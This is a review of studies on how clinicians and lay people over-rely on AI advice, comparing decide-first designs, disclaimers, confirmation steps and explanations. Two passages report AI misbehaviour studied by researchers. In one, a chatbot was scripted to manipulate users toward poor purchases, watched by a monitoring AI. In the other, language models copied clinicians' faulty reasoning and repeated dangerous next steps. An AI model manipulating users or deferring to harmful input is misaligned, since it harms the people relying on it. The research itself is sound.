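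| Participants who were correct | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgement, AI right (correct in both cases) | 35% | 63% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's assessment, AI wrong | 43% | 34% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who judged first had a large advantage, but they lost most of it after seeing the AI's assessment. The remaining gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. Only 10 of these 74 participants accepted the wrong assessment outright. The counts imply that another 32 ended on "medium", which for many was presumably a compromise between the testimony and the AI. The second row shows how much a correct assessment helped people who saw it early, but it does not measure under-reliance, because the other group had not yet seen the AI's assessment when it made those judgements.

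The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer testimony, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Again, judging first produced better unaided judgements in those three cases. After seeing the AI's assessment, 31% of the people who had judged first got all three right, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI first. When the AI was right, the two groups' own judgements did not differ significantly.

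These participants deferred to the AI, while the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study almost never did. Expertise probably explains some of the contrast, but the screens also differed. The radiologists' first answers stayed in place unless they went back and changed them, which took work with about four disagreements per x-ray. In the legal task, the last screen asked people to confirm or modify the AI's assessment. Their earlier answer no longer counted, and agreeing was quickest. An interface can therefore ask people to decide first and still make the AI's answer the default. Making the first judgement binding would prevent this, but the AI could then not help a clinician who had made a mistake.

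Yan's experiment shows that the protection can last until the final answer. In each of 12 classroom scenarios, 240 trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and the reason for it, a third of them without AI. The advice, which GPT-4 had drafted and Yan had edited, was misleading in six scenarios. When it was misleading, trainees who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of the other AI group of choosing both the right plan and the right reason. When it was right, their odds were 0.82 times those of the other AI group. That difference was not significant (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), but a real loss remains possible.

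It is unclear why the benefit lasted here but not in the legal task. Having to choose a reason may have given the trainees an argument to test the advice against, whereas a rating of "low probability of guilt" is easy to shift. Yan did not measure what participants were thinking. The groups also differed in more than timing, since only the judge-first group committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

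### Trials with physicians

Trials with physicians have not shown which order is better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 US physicians, nearly all specialists or trainees in internal medicine, in the winter of 2024–25. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse the case itself and then compare its analysis with the physician's. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered with the help of ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and finally had to revise their answers or keep them.

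The decide-first physicians scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards, while the AI-first group scored 85%. The AI-first group's final score was 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so neither order was clearly better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

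The researchers planted no errors and did not report separate results for right and wrong suggestions. The nearest substitute for those results is the change in the decide-first physicians' scores for diagnosis and next steps after they saw the AI's analysis. Scores rose in 52 cases (about 36%) and fell in 12 (about 8%). The AI working alone averaged 87%. When an adviser is that much better than the person it advises, moving towards its answer usually helps, whether or not the person has thought the case through. This alone may explain the AI-first group's advantage.

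Physicians spent an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI's answer came first and 688 seconds when their own came first, a difference that was not significant. However, six physicians in the decide-first group had not followed the instructions in every case. Some had pasted in the case without their own answers. Without those six, the decide-first average was 723 seconds, and the gap of 92 seconds was significant. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it removes people from only one group, but a delay of one to one and a half minutes on a ten-minute case seems plausible.

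*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025) supports deciding first. Physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses without AI, with AI advice shown alongside the clinical information, or with AI advice shown after they had made an initial diagnosis. They were most accurate when the advice came last and least accurate without it. Those who decided first were better at telling right advice from wrong. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, the opposite of what the commitment account predicts. The researchers attributed this to more thorough reading of the clinical information and more active engagement with the AI's reasons. Thinking aloud, which clinicians don't normally do at work, may have encouraged that engagement.

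In *The Devil's Advocate*, the effect of deciding first depended on how hard the case was. Thirty experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, both by deciding before they saw the AI's input and by seeing it from the start. Deciding first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could lower performance in difficult ones, where the physicians resisted the AI's input. The researchers attribute this resistance to professional identity, since experts who have already committed to an answer can feel that a contradiction challenges their authority. Showing the AI's input from the start provoked less resistance but brought a risk of automation bias in simpler cases. Sticking to a first judgement may also do the most damage in difficult cases simply because that judgement is most likely to be wrong there.

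Besides accuracy, a hospital might choose this order because patients may prefer it. In the first of two experiments reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people who read descriptions of medical consultations volunteered that they would prefer the physician to form an assessment before getting help from AI.

### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

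A language model's answer can change if the prompt includes the clinician's opinion, whereas older CAD software marked the same spots whatever the radiologist thought. Everett and colleagues noticed this effect of the prompt in a sample of 58 cases from their trial. When the physician had gone first and pasted in three diagnoses, the AI's own list contained all three in 48% of cases, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers while making its analysis. When the AI had gone first, the figure was 3%. Physicians who decided first were therefore often getting a second opinion that partly repeated their own, which may have put that order at a disadvantage in the trial.

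Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, followed this up in simulations without live clinicians. They gave 61 published case records to 21 configurations of eight language models, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning attached. Reasoning that included the correct diagnosis made the models list it an average of 20.4 percentage points more often, although some of this increase came from copying. When the reasoning lacked the correct diagnosis, the models listed it an average of 5.4 points less often than they did without any reasoning attached.

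The models varied widely. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points when shown the faulty reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting had no measurable loss. The faulty reasoning also contained unwise next steps, which clinicians had graded by potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 90% of the steps graded as potentially severe, and Gemini 3 Pro, again at its high setting, repeated 31%. Newer models may therefore be more independent second readers than the one in the physician trial, but even Gemini 3 Pro repeated some dangerous suggestions.

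When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was unsure, the models regained the accuracy they had lost. Software could also avoid the problem by storing the clinician's answer and sending the model only the case at first. After the model had produced its own analysis, the software could send it the clinician's answer so that it could compare the two.

### When both make the same mistake

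If the clinician and the AI have made the same mistake, deciding first exposes no conflict. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this can matter. In one experiment, 86 lay people in Germany judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. In the decide-first condition, participants saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own, and they then had to enter a second decision. In another condition, the AI's answer was always visible.

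Overall accuracy was about the same, at 93.2% when participants decided first and 92.3% when the AI was always visible. But the effects on right and wrong suggestions were the opposite of those in the veterinary experiment. When the AI was right, participants who decided first ended up rejecting its answer in 4.3% of cases, compared with 6.0% when it was always visible. When the AI was wrong, those who decided first ended up with its answer in 38% of cases, compared with 28% when it was always visible.

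In about a quarter of the cases the AI got wrong, participants had already made the same mistake, so no message appeared to signal disagreement. When a wrong AI contradicted a correct first answer, participants kept their answer 84% of the time. Showing the AI only when it disagrees would spare a busy clinician many interruptions, but users soon learn that no message means agreement. Having to enter a second decision also seems to have kept participants open to changing their minds. They switched in 44% of disagreements, far more often than the veterinary radiologists, who did not have to answer again.

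Kokje and colleagues also let 80 other participants choose whether to see the AI's answer by pressing a key, which they did for 27% of the pairs. Having this choice made no difference to overall accuracy. Participants tended to ask for the answer when they were unsure and then follow it, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't ask, they missed some good advice.

Clinicians, too, are affected when an AI shares their mistakes. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) examined this using their tumour-cell experiment, in which pathology experts made each estimate first alone and later with AI. The closer the AI's figure was to an expert's own mistaken estimate, the more closely the expert's final answer matched the AI's. Part of this link would appear even if the experts had ignored the AI and simply repeated estimates that were already close to its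 figure. But the experts also tended to be more confident when the AI agreed with their earlier estimate, which repetition alone would not explain. Time pressure weakened the link between their earlier mistakes and their agreement with the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the physicians changed a wrong decision after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors in the study.

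## Do warnings and confirmation steps change what clinicians accept?

Warnings and confirmation steps are easier to add to existing software than a decide-first design because they don't change the order of work. The AI's suggestion appears as usual, and the clinician sees a message or has to complete an extra step before acting on it.

Warnings and confirmation steps vary greatly in how much work they require of clinicians. A general disclaimer, such as a line stating that AI can make mistakes, leaves clinicians to work out which suggestions to doubt. A case-specific warning appears only when something about a suggestion looks wrong, for instance when a proposed drug conflicts with a recorded allergy. It shows clinicians where to look, but the software must have an independent way to detect likely errors. An agree-or-disagree question makes clinicians take a position on the suggestion, although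 they can click "agree" without thinking. Requiring a reason makes them explain their decision, which takes longest.

### A pop-up for general practitioners

In *Unseen but Influential* (2026), Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues combined a general reminder with an agree-or-disagree question. Ten general practitioners each worked through two written cases on a mock-up of a patient-record system. They thought aloud, entered their notes and clicked a button to get a diagnosis with a short explanation. The researchers had generated both diagnoses with GPT-4 in advance, although the system appeared to be a working AI.

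In one version of the mock-up, the diagnosis appeared as soon as the doctor clicked. In the other, the doctor first saw a pop-up reminder of their responsibility, then a question about whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Doctors could edit the diagnosis in both versions. Each doctor used both, in random order, with a different case for each.

| | Changed the diagnosis without the pop-up | Left it unchanged without the pop-up |
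|---|---|---|
| Changed the diagnosis with the pop-up | 3 | 4 |
| Left it unchanged with the pop-up | 0 | 3 |

Seven doctors changed the diagnosis with the pop-up and three without it. Hallaert and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of .0455. They used McNemar's test, which suits experiments where each person takes part in both conditions. The test ignores the six doctors who did the same thing both times and asks whether the other four split more unevenly than chance would explain. If *b* doctors made a change only with the pop-up and *c* only without it, the test statistic is

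χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (4 − 0)² / 4 = 4.

Converting this figure to a p-value of .0455 relies on the chi-square distribution, an approximation that works well only when *b* + *c* is much larger than four. With so few people, it is easy to calculate the probability exactly. If the pop-up made no difference, each of the four doctors was as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a tossed coin. The probability that all four would fall on the same side is

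2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

A split at least this uneven would therefore occur by chance one time in eight, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Four to nil is the most uneven split possible with four doctors, so the exact test could not have given a significant result. That would have taken at least six doctors, all on the same side. The pop-up may still have had an effect, but this experiment was too small to establish one.

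Even a real increase in changes would not show that the doctors decided better, because Hallaert and colleagues did not score the final diagnoses as right or wrong. They describe no planted errors, and a general practitioner had reviewed both suggestions for relevance and realism. Some doctors may therefore have replaced a good diagnosis with a worse one, which would be under-reliance. Others may have made sensible adjustments, since four of the ten doctors found the suggestions too focused on hospital situations.

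In interviews afterwards, none of the doctors said they had noticed a difference between the two versions. Some had accepted a diagnosis they disagreed with, and two had found ways to reconcile the AI's diagnosis with their own. Three doctors who only partly agreed with the suggestion left it unchanged in both versions. The mock-up may have encouraged this by pre-filling the diagnosis, which made keeping it less work than correcting it. Hallaert and colleagues advise designers to avoid pre-filled answers for this reason.

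The other measurements add little evidence. The doctors' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, widened more with the pop-up, but the difference was not significant and the analysis covered only eight people. The doctors rated usability only once, for the version without the pop-up, so the researchers had no second rating to compare it with when they concluded that the friction did not harm usability in the short term.

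### What a general disclaimer achieves

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested disclaimers on their own and counted the errors. They recruited no clinicians for their three experiments. The first had 175 university students, and the other two had 198 and 243 people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

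Participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was in the majority. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples as positive or negative, 50 of them correctly. The ten it mislabelled all had the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI, to test whether they would repeat its mistake.

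The disclaimer appeared once, before the first stage. In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third group received no figure. The disclaimer in the second and third experiments had no numbers, only a statement that AI systems "are not infallible" and could be biased or make wrong recommendations. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

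| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first stage | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that 20% were wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told that 80% were correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | Disclaimer | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No disclaimer | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Disclaimer | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No disclaimer | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Disclaimer, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

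There were only two possible answers, so for everyone who had the AI, the first-stage error rate is also the over-reliance rate.

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who received no figure, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted stage. They did not differ significantly from people who read that 80% were correct. Earlier work by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, also found no difference between the two wordings. Vicente and Matute nevertheless recommend emphasising the risk of error instead of the AI's accuracy.

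The best evidence for disclaimers comes from the second experiment, where a general one-sentence disclaimer cut over-reliance from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated the procedure with the same sentence, but over-reliance was 32% with it and 35% without it, which was not a significant difference. Combining the two experiments gives roughly 24% with the disclaimer and 32% without it. That would be a worthwhile reduction for a single sentence, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

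Much of the AI's influence remained despite the disclaimer. In the third experiment, people who had the AI and the disclaimer made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked without AI, who got only 4% wrong.

The disclaimer may have done more to stop people from carrying the AI's mistake into their later work. After the researchers switched the AI off in the third experiment, people who had seen the disclaimer made errors on 15% of these samples, compared with 24% for those who had not. Only the group without the disclaimer did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence of protection, but the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly. The first two experiments included a further test on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The disclaimers did not significantly improve results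 on this test, and people with and without one were about equally likely to follow the direction of the AI's earlier mistakes.

Not knowing about the AI's errors cannot fully explain why people followed it. By the end of the third experiment, 85% of the people who had seen the disclaimer said they had noticed errors, as did 81% of those who had not seen it. Both groups estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. Most participants evidently knew that the AI made mistakes, but some still followed it on samples that people without AI classified easily. A disclaimer tells users that the AI can be wrong, but they still have to judge whether it is wrong about the sample on the screen.

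People made about as many errors with the disclaimers as without them on the samples that the AI labelled correctly, so the disclaimers did not noticeably increase under-reliance. This is unsurprising, because anyone who doubted a label could check it by looking at the colours. A doctor who becomes more suspicious of a proposed diagnosis may have no such quick check, and so could reject more good advice.

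An experiment on hiring shows that a disclaimer can increase checking without improving decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with the help of a mock AI dashboard that had misjudged three of each ten. Participants who had read that such systems can make errors opened more of the detailed pages for the first job, an average of 15 compared with 8 in the control group. Yet they did not choose significantly better applicants for either job, and they rated their own decisions more highly. The task left little room for improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

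Another group in the same experiment read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. These participants did not check significantly more or choose better than the control group. This result is a reason to doubt that the reminder about responsibility had much effect in the experiment with general practitioners. If that pop-up had an effect, the question that followed the reminder may have mattered more. But doctors already have real responsibility for patients, so they may react differently from students playing recruiters.

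### Warnings about a particular suggestion

A warning might do more if it appeared when the AI was giving bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested this outside medicine with 150 people in the United States. Participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a GPT-4o-based chatbot, which the researchers had scripted to steer them towards poor choices, such as an overpriced hotel with a low rating. A second AI system monitored the conversation, and an on-screen animated dog warned the user when the system detected manipulation.

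Participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations that the chatbot was steering them towards when they saw no warnings, and 53.7% when they saw immediate warnings. Another group got the same warnings but also had to write a reply. They followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment cannot rule out that writing a reply helps a little or does some harm, but it gives no support for adding one. Two further groups learned about manipulation before they started, one with a required reply and one without. Neither followed significantly fewer of the steered recommendations than the group without warnings.

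The immediate warnings worked, evidently without teaching participants to spot manipulation. Four fifths of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who saw the warnings did not report significantly greater awareness afterwards. The main result covers only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also made people less likely to accept good ones.

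This design would be hard to transfer to a hospital because the warning depends on a second system that can recognise bad advice. In the experiment, the researchers knew where they had placed the manipulation, and the monitor matched their script about 80% of the time. Wrong diagnoses would probably be harder to detect than flattery or a sales pitch. Frequent false warnings could also cause alert fatigue.

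More demanding steps have also failed in a mental health setting. In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing interventions with 373 participants, who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with the help of AI recommendations. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the interventions reduced the bias from the recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. In their short account, Poonsiriwong and colleagues do not specify whether the participants were clinicians or which steps they had to complete, so it is unclear whether a warning or a confirmation step would fail with psychiatrists.

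The result is still important because it contrasts with the experiment on meals by Buçinca and colleagues, in which forcing designs reduced over-reliance. The results may differ because people who stop to think about a meal can draw on what they know about food, while someone judging whether a stranger will become violent may have little to check the AI's recommendation against, however long they pause.

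Changing the suggestion itself may work better in such cases. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical help or the police in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions remained unbiased.

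This kind of flag adds no click or delay, but the user still has to decide what to do, which makes it harder to adopt the AI's conclusion without thinking. But participants may also have resisted the biased flags because they paid little attention to them, in which case accurate flags would not help them much either.

### An extra click on accepting or on overriding

Requiring an extra step to accept an AI suggestion should make users accept fewer suggestions, which tends to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Requiring the extra step to override a suggestion should have the opposite effects.

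*SimClinician*, the simulation of psychologists working with a diagnostic AI, required an extra step to override the AI's suggestions. This raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points across hundreds of thousands of simulated decisions about depression and post-traumatic stress, based on recordings of 276 interviews.

The simulation's rules largely guaranteed this result. The program randomly chooses whether each simulated psychologist accepts the AI's assessment, raises its severity or lowers it, based on that psychologist's probability of doing each. When the confirmation step is on, the program turns an override into an acceptance if the probability of that override was below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30%, and a psychologist has a 50% chance of accepting, a 25% chance of raising the severity and a 25% chance of lowering it. Both overrides fall below the threshold, so the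 confirmation step increases this psychologist's acceptance rate from 50% to 100%.

The 22.9 points therefore depend on the programmers' assumption about how extra clicks deter people, and are not evidence of how real psychologists behave. Nor is the finding that the step hardly slowed decisions down, because 95% of the simulated decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, far too short for a person to read an assessment and think about it. The paper also presents a small fall in upward overrides as a benefit, since these can lead to unnecessary care, but a psychologist who raises the severity may have correctly spotted an illness that the AI underestimated.

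Whether an extra step before overriding an AI suggestion does harm depends on which overrides it prevents. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 yes-or-no suggestions, of which 900 are right. Without a confirmation step, clinicians accept 50 of the 100 wrong suggestions and reject 45 of the 900 right ones. Now suppose that either a step before accepting turns a random fifth of acceptances into rejections, or a step before overriding turns a random fifth of overrides into acceptances.

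| Confirmation step | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 50% | 5% | 95 |
| On accepting | 72.4% | 40% | 24% | 256 |
| On overriding | 92.4% | 60% | 4% | 96 |

The step on accepting prevents ten acceptances of wrong advice but causes 171 rejections of right advice. The step on overriding leaves the total number of wrong decisions almost unchanged, because it prevents nearly as many mistaken overrides as correct ones. Real clinicians would not respond at random, and many would click again and accept. But the example shows why a step on accepting must direct clinicians' attention to the evidence and not just make accepting more annoying.

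Adding a step before clinicians can override advice makes more sense when the advice is nearly always right and ignoring it is dangerous. *SimClinician* cites work on electronic health record prompts that required clinicians to briefly justify an exception, which reduced inappropriate prescribing. Those prompts were meant to get clinicians to follow a safety rule, whereas a design against over-reliance has to help them override the advice when it is wrong.

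Designers could also make accepting and rejecting a suggestion take equal effort, for example by requiring a reason for either choice. The agree-or-disagree question that Hallaert and colleagues used took one click to answer either way. But a doctor who disagreed then had to rewrite the diagnosis, while one who agreed could leave it as it was.

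## Do explanations make clinicians check the AI?

A confirmation step makes clinicians pause over a suggestion but gives them nothing to check it against. Explanations are meant to give them something to check by showing some of the basis for the AI's answer. They add little delay, and clinicians can ignore them.

| Display | What the clinician sees | What it helps to check | What it leaves open |
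|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colours over the parts of an image that most influenced the AI | Whether the AI used a relevant part of the image | Why that part led to this diagnosis |
| Box | An outline around a suspected finding | Whether anything at that spot looks abnormal | Whether the AI missed something elsewhere |
| Similar case | An earlier patient's image with the suggested diagnosis | Whether the two images look alike | Whether other diagnoses would match as well |
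| List of factors | The symptoms, results or history that most influenced the AI | Whether those factors matter for this decision | Whether the AI overlooked a more important one |
| Written reasoning | An argument leading to the suggestion | Each step, against the record and medical knowledge | Whether the model really reached its answer that way |
| Linked sources | Links from statements to the record or a guideline | Whether the source supports the statement | What the AI left out |
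| Confidence score | A percentage, or a label such as "low confidence" | Which suggestions deserve a closer look | What might be wrong with them |

Explanations could help clinicians check the AI, because a reason may be easier to contest than a bare answer. A physician who reads "pneumonia, 85%" can only agree or disagree, but one who sees that the AI relied on the patient's shoulder blade has grounds to reject the suggestion. However, a reason may also make a suggestion more convincing, whether the suggestion is right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that written explanations made people more likely to accept right advice but did not measurably help them override wrong advice. Better overall accuracy with explanations is therefore weak evidence that people are checking the AI.

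### A heat map over the wrong part of the x-ray

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heat maps on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest x-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. After two cases without AI, they saw six with an AI model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps as well.

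Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, so anyone who understood them had good reason to dismiss the prediction.

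| AI model and display | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With heat maps, clinicians regained about a fifth of the accuracy they had lost to the biased model. That improvement of 2.3 percentage points was not significant, and its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a substantial benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

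Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. With these heat maps, they had to know that a bright area had influenced the prediction, then realise that bones can reveal a patient's age but not pneumonia. Many real errors would be harder to spot. For example, if a model misclassifies fluid from heart failure as pneumonia, its heat map may cover the lungs, as it would for a correct diagnosis.

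Heat maps may also add little when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions, and to 88.5% with both predictions and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

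### Boxes, similar cases and lists of factors

A box is easier to read than a heat map. Researchers led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood at Johns Hopkins University compared boxes with example x-rays in an experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician looked at eight chest x-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. The AI explained its diagnosis to some physicians by putting a box around the area it was based on, and to others by showing a typical x-ray of a patient with that diagnosis.

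RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that when the AI's advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time if the advice was explained with boxes and 85.3% if it was explained with similar cases. When the advice was wrong, these rates fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, and the difference between them was not significant. Boxes therefore reduced under-reliance compared with similar cases but had no measurable effect on over-reliance. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

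The researchers also measured "simple trust", which combines how much physicians agreed with the advice and how quickly. Boxes increased it even when the advice was wrong, and the researchers warned that this could lead to over-reliance. But physicians were wrong about as often with a box as without one, and they spent less time on the advice when it had a box (about 19 seconds compared with 23), so the boxes may have led them to the same mistakes faster.

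Explanations that list the factors behind a recommendation have produced a more worrying but less certain result. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices without AI, eight with correct simulated recommendations and four with incorrect ones.

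Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with a list of four items from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the AI, or with rules of thumb for prescribing, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The rest had a placebo explanation, which was only that the AI had used the patient's diagnostic codes. Five experts had scored every drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Without AI, the clinicians' choices scored 0.357 on average.

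| Explanation | Average score, right recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of factors | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered scores overall. The drop was largest with the list of factors, the only explanation with which wrong advice led to significantly worse choices than no AI. The difference between 0.262 with the list and 0.298 with no explanation could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that the list made bad advice more persuasive. It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations protected the clinicians.

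Explanations didn't make good advice more useful either. The simulated AI would have scored 0.667 by itself, but clinicians who received correct recommendations scored only 0.384, not significantly better than when they worked alone. For many participants, relying too little on the AI was a bigger problem than relying on it too much. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug just 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it.

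### When is checking worth the effort?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* offers a reason why so many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance. A person who receives a suggestion can accept it, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the suggestion. If checking takes about as much effort as solving the problem, the explanation hasn't helped much, and many people will accept the suggestion unchecked. The researchers argue that most earlier experiments used explanations of this kind. On their account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

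A simplified formula shows what is involved. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are right, *d* the chance that a check exposes a wrong one, *B* the benefit of avoiding a wrong decision and *c* the effort of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*dB* > *c*.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a check catches half of its errors, and a clinician would spend up to 20 minutes to avoid one wrong decision. A check is then worth up to one minute of the clinician's time (0.1 × 0.5 × 20). If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a check is worth up to 12 seconds. As AI becomes more accurate, clinicians will therefore have less reason to look at its explanations unless the explanations also become quicker to check.

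The researchers tested their account with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, but in harder ones, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more. In another experiment, with 114 people, paying more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that some people had chosen not to check because it wasn't worth the effort.

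Mazes are a favourable test because anyone can follow a path to see if it reaches the exit. In medicine, a quick check may reveal very little about whether the AI is right. An explanation can make *c* small but leave *d* close to zero. The heat maps from the biased model may have done this for clinicians who didn't know how to interpret them.

### Checking a boxed lesion

On this account, boxes should help when the AI raises a false alarm, because the radiologist can look at one small area, see nothing suspicious and reject the mark. They should help little when the AI misses a cancer, because no box marks it and the radiologist still has to search the whole image.

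*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on both situations. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest x-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the others, a fake AI labelled each x-ray "normal" or "abnormal" and got 12 wrong, missing four cancers and raising eight false alarms.

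The researchers also varied whether the AI's result would supposedly stay in the patient's file. In one session they told the radiologists that they would keep it, and in another that they would delete it. In the last session the result was again to be kept, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every x-ray labelled "abnormal". The analysis covers five radiologists, because the sixth had suspected the deception. These are the error rates on the 12 x-rays that the AI got wrong:

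| Session | Cancers not followed up (AI said "normal") | Healthy patients sent for CT (AI said "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label only, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label only, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, result kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The results were nearly the opposite of the prediction. When the AI result was kept in both cases, adding boxes made little difference to false alarms (86.0% and 80.5%, not significant), but radiologists missed significantly fewer of the cancers that the AI had labelled "normal", where there was no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on the x-rays labelled "abnormal" and so left radiologists with more attention for the others. This would be an indirect benefit that is missing from the simple version of the cost-benefit account.

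The finding is weak evidence either way. Five radiologists reading four missed cancers gives only 20 readings per session, so the improvement from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had read the same x-rays three times.

The effect of keeping the result in the file is similarly small. Radiologists sent more healthy patients for CT when they believed the AI's false alarm would stay on file (86.0%) than when they thought the researchers would delete it (80.5%). The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about two readings in 40. Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists feel safer agreeing with an AI whose result is on record because they could be sued. No one could sue the participants over a research reading, so the pressure to agree may be stronger in clinical practice.

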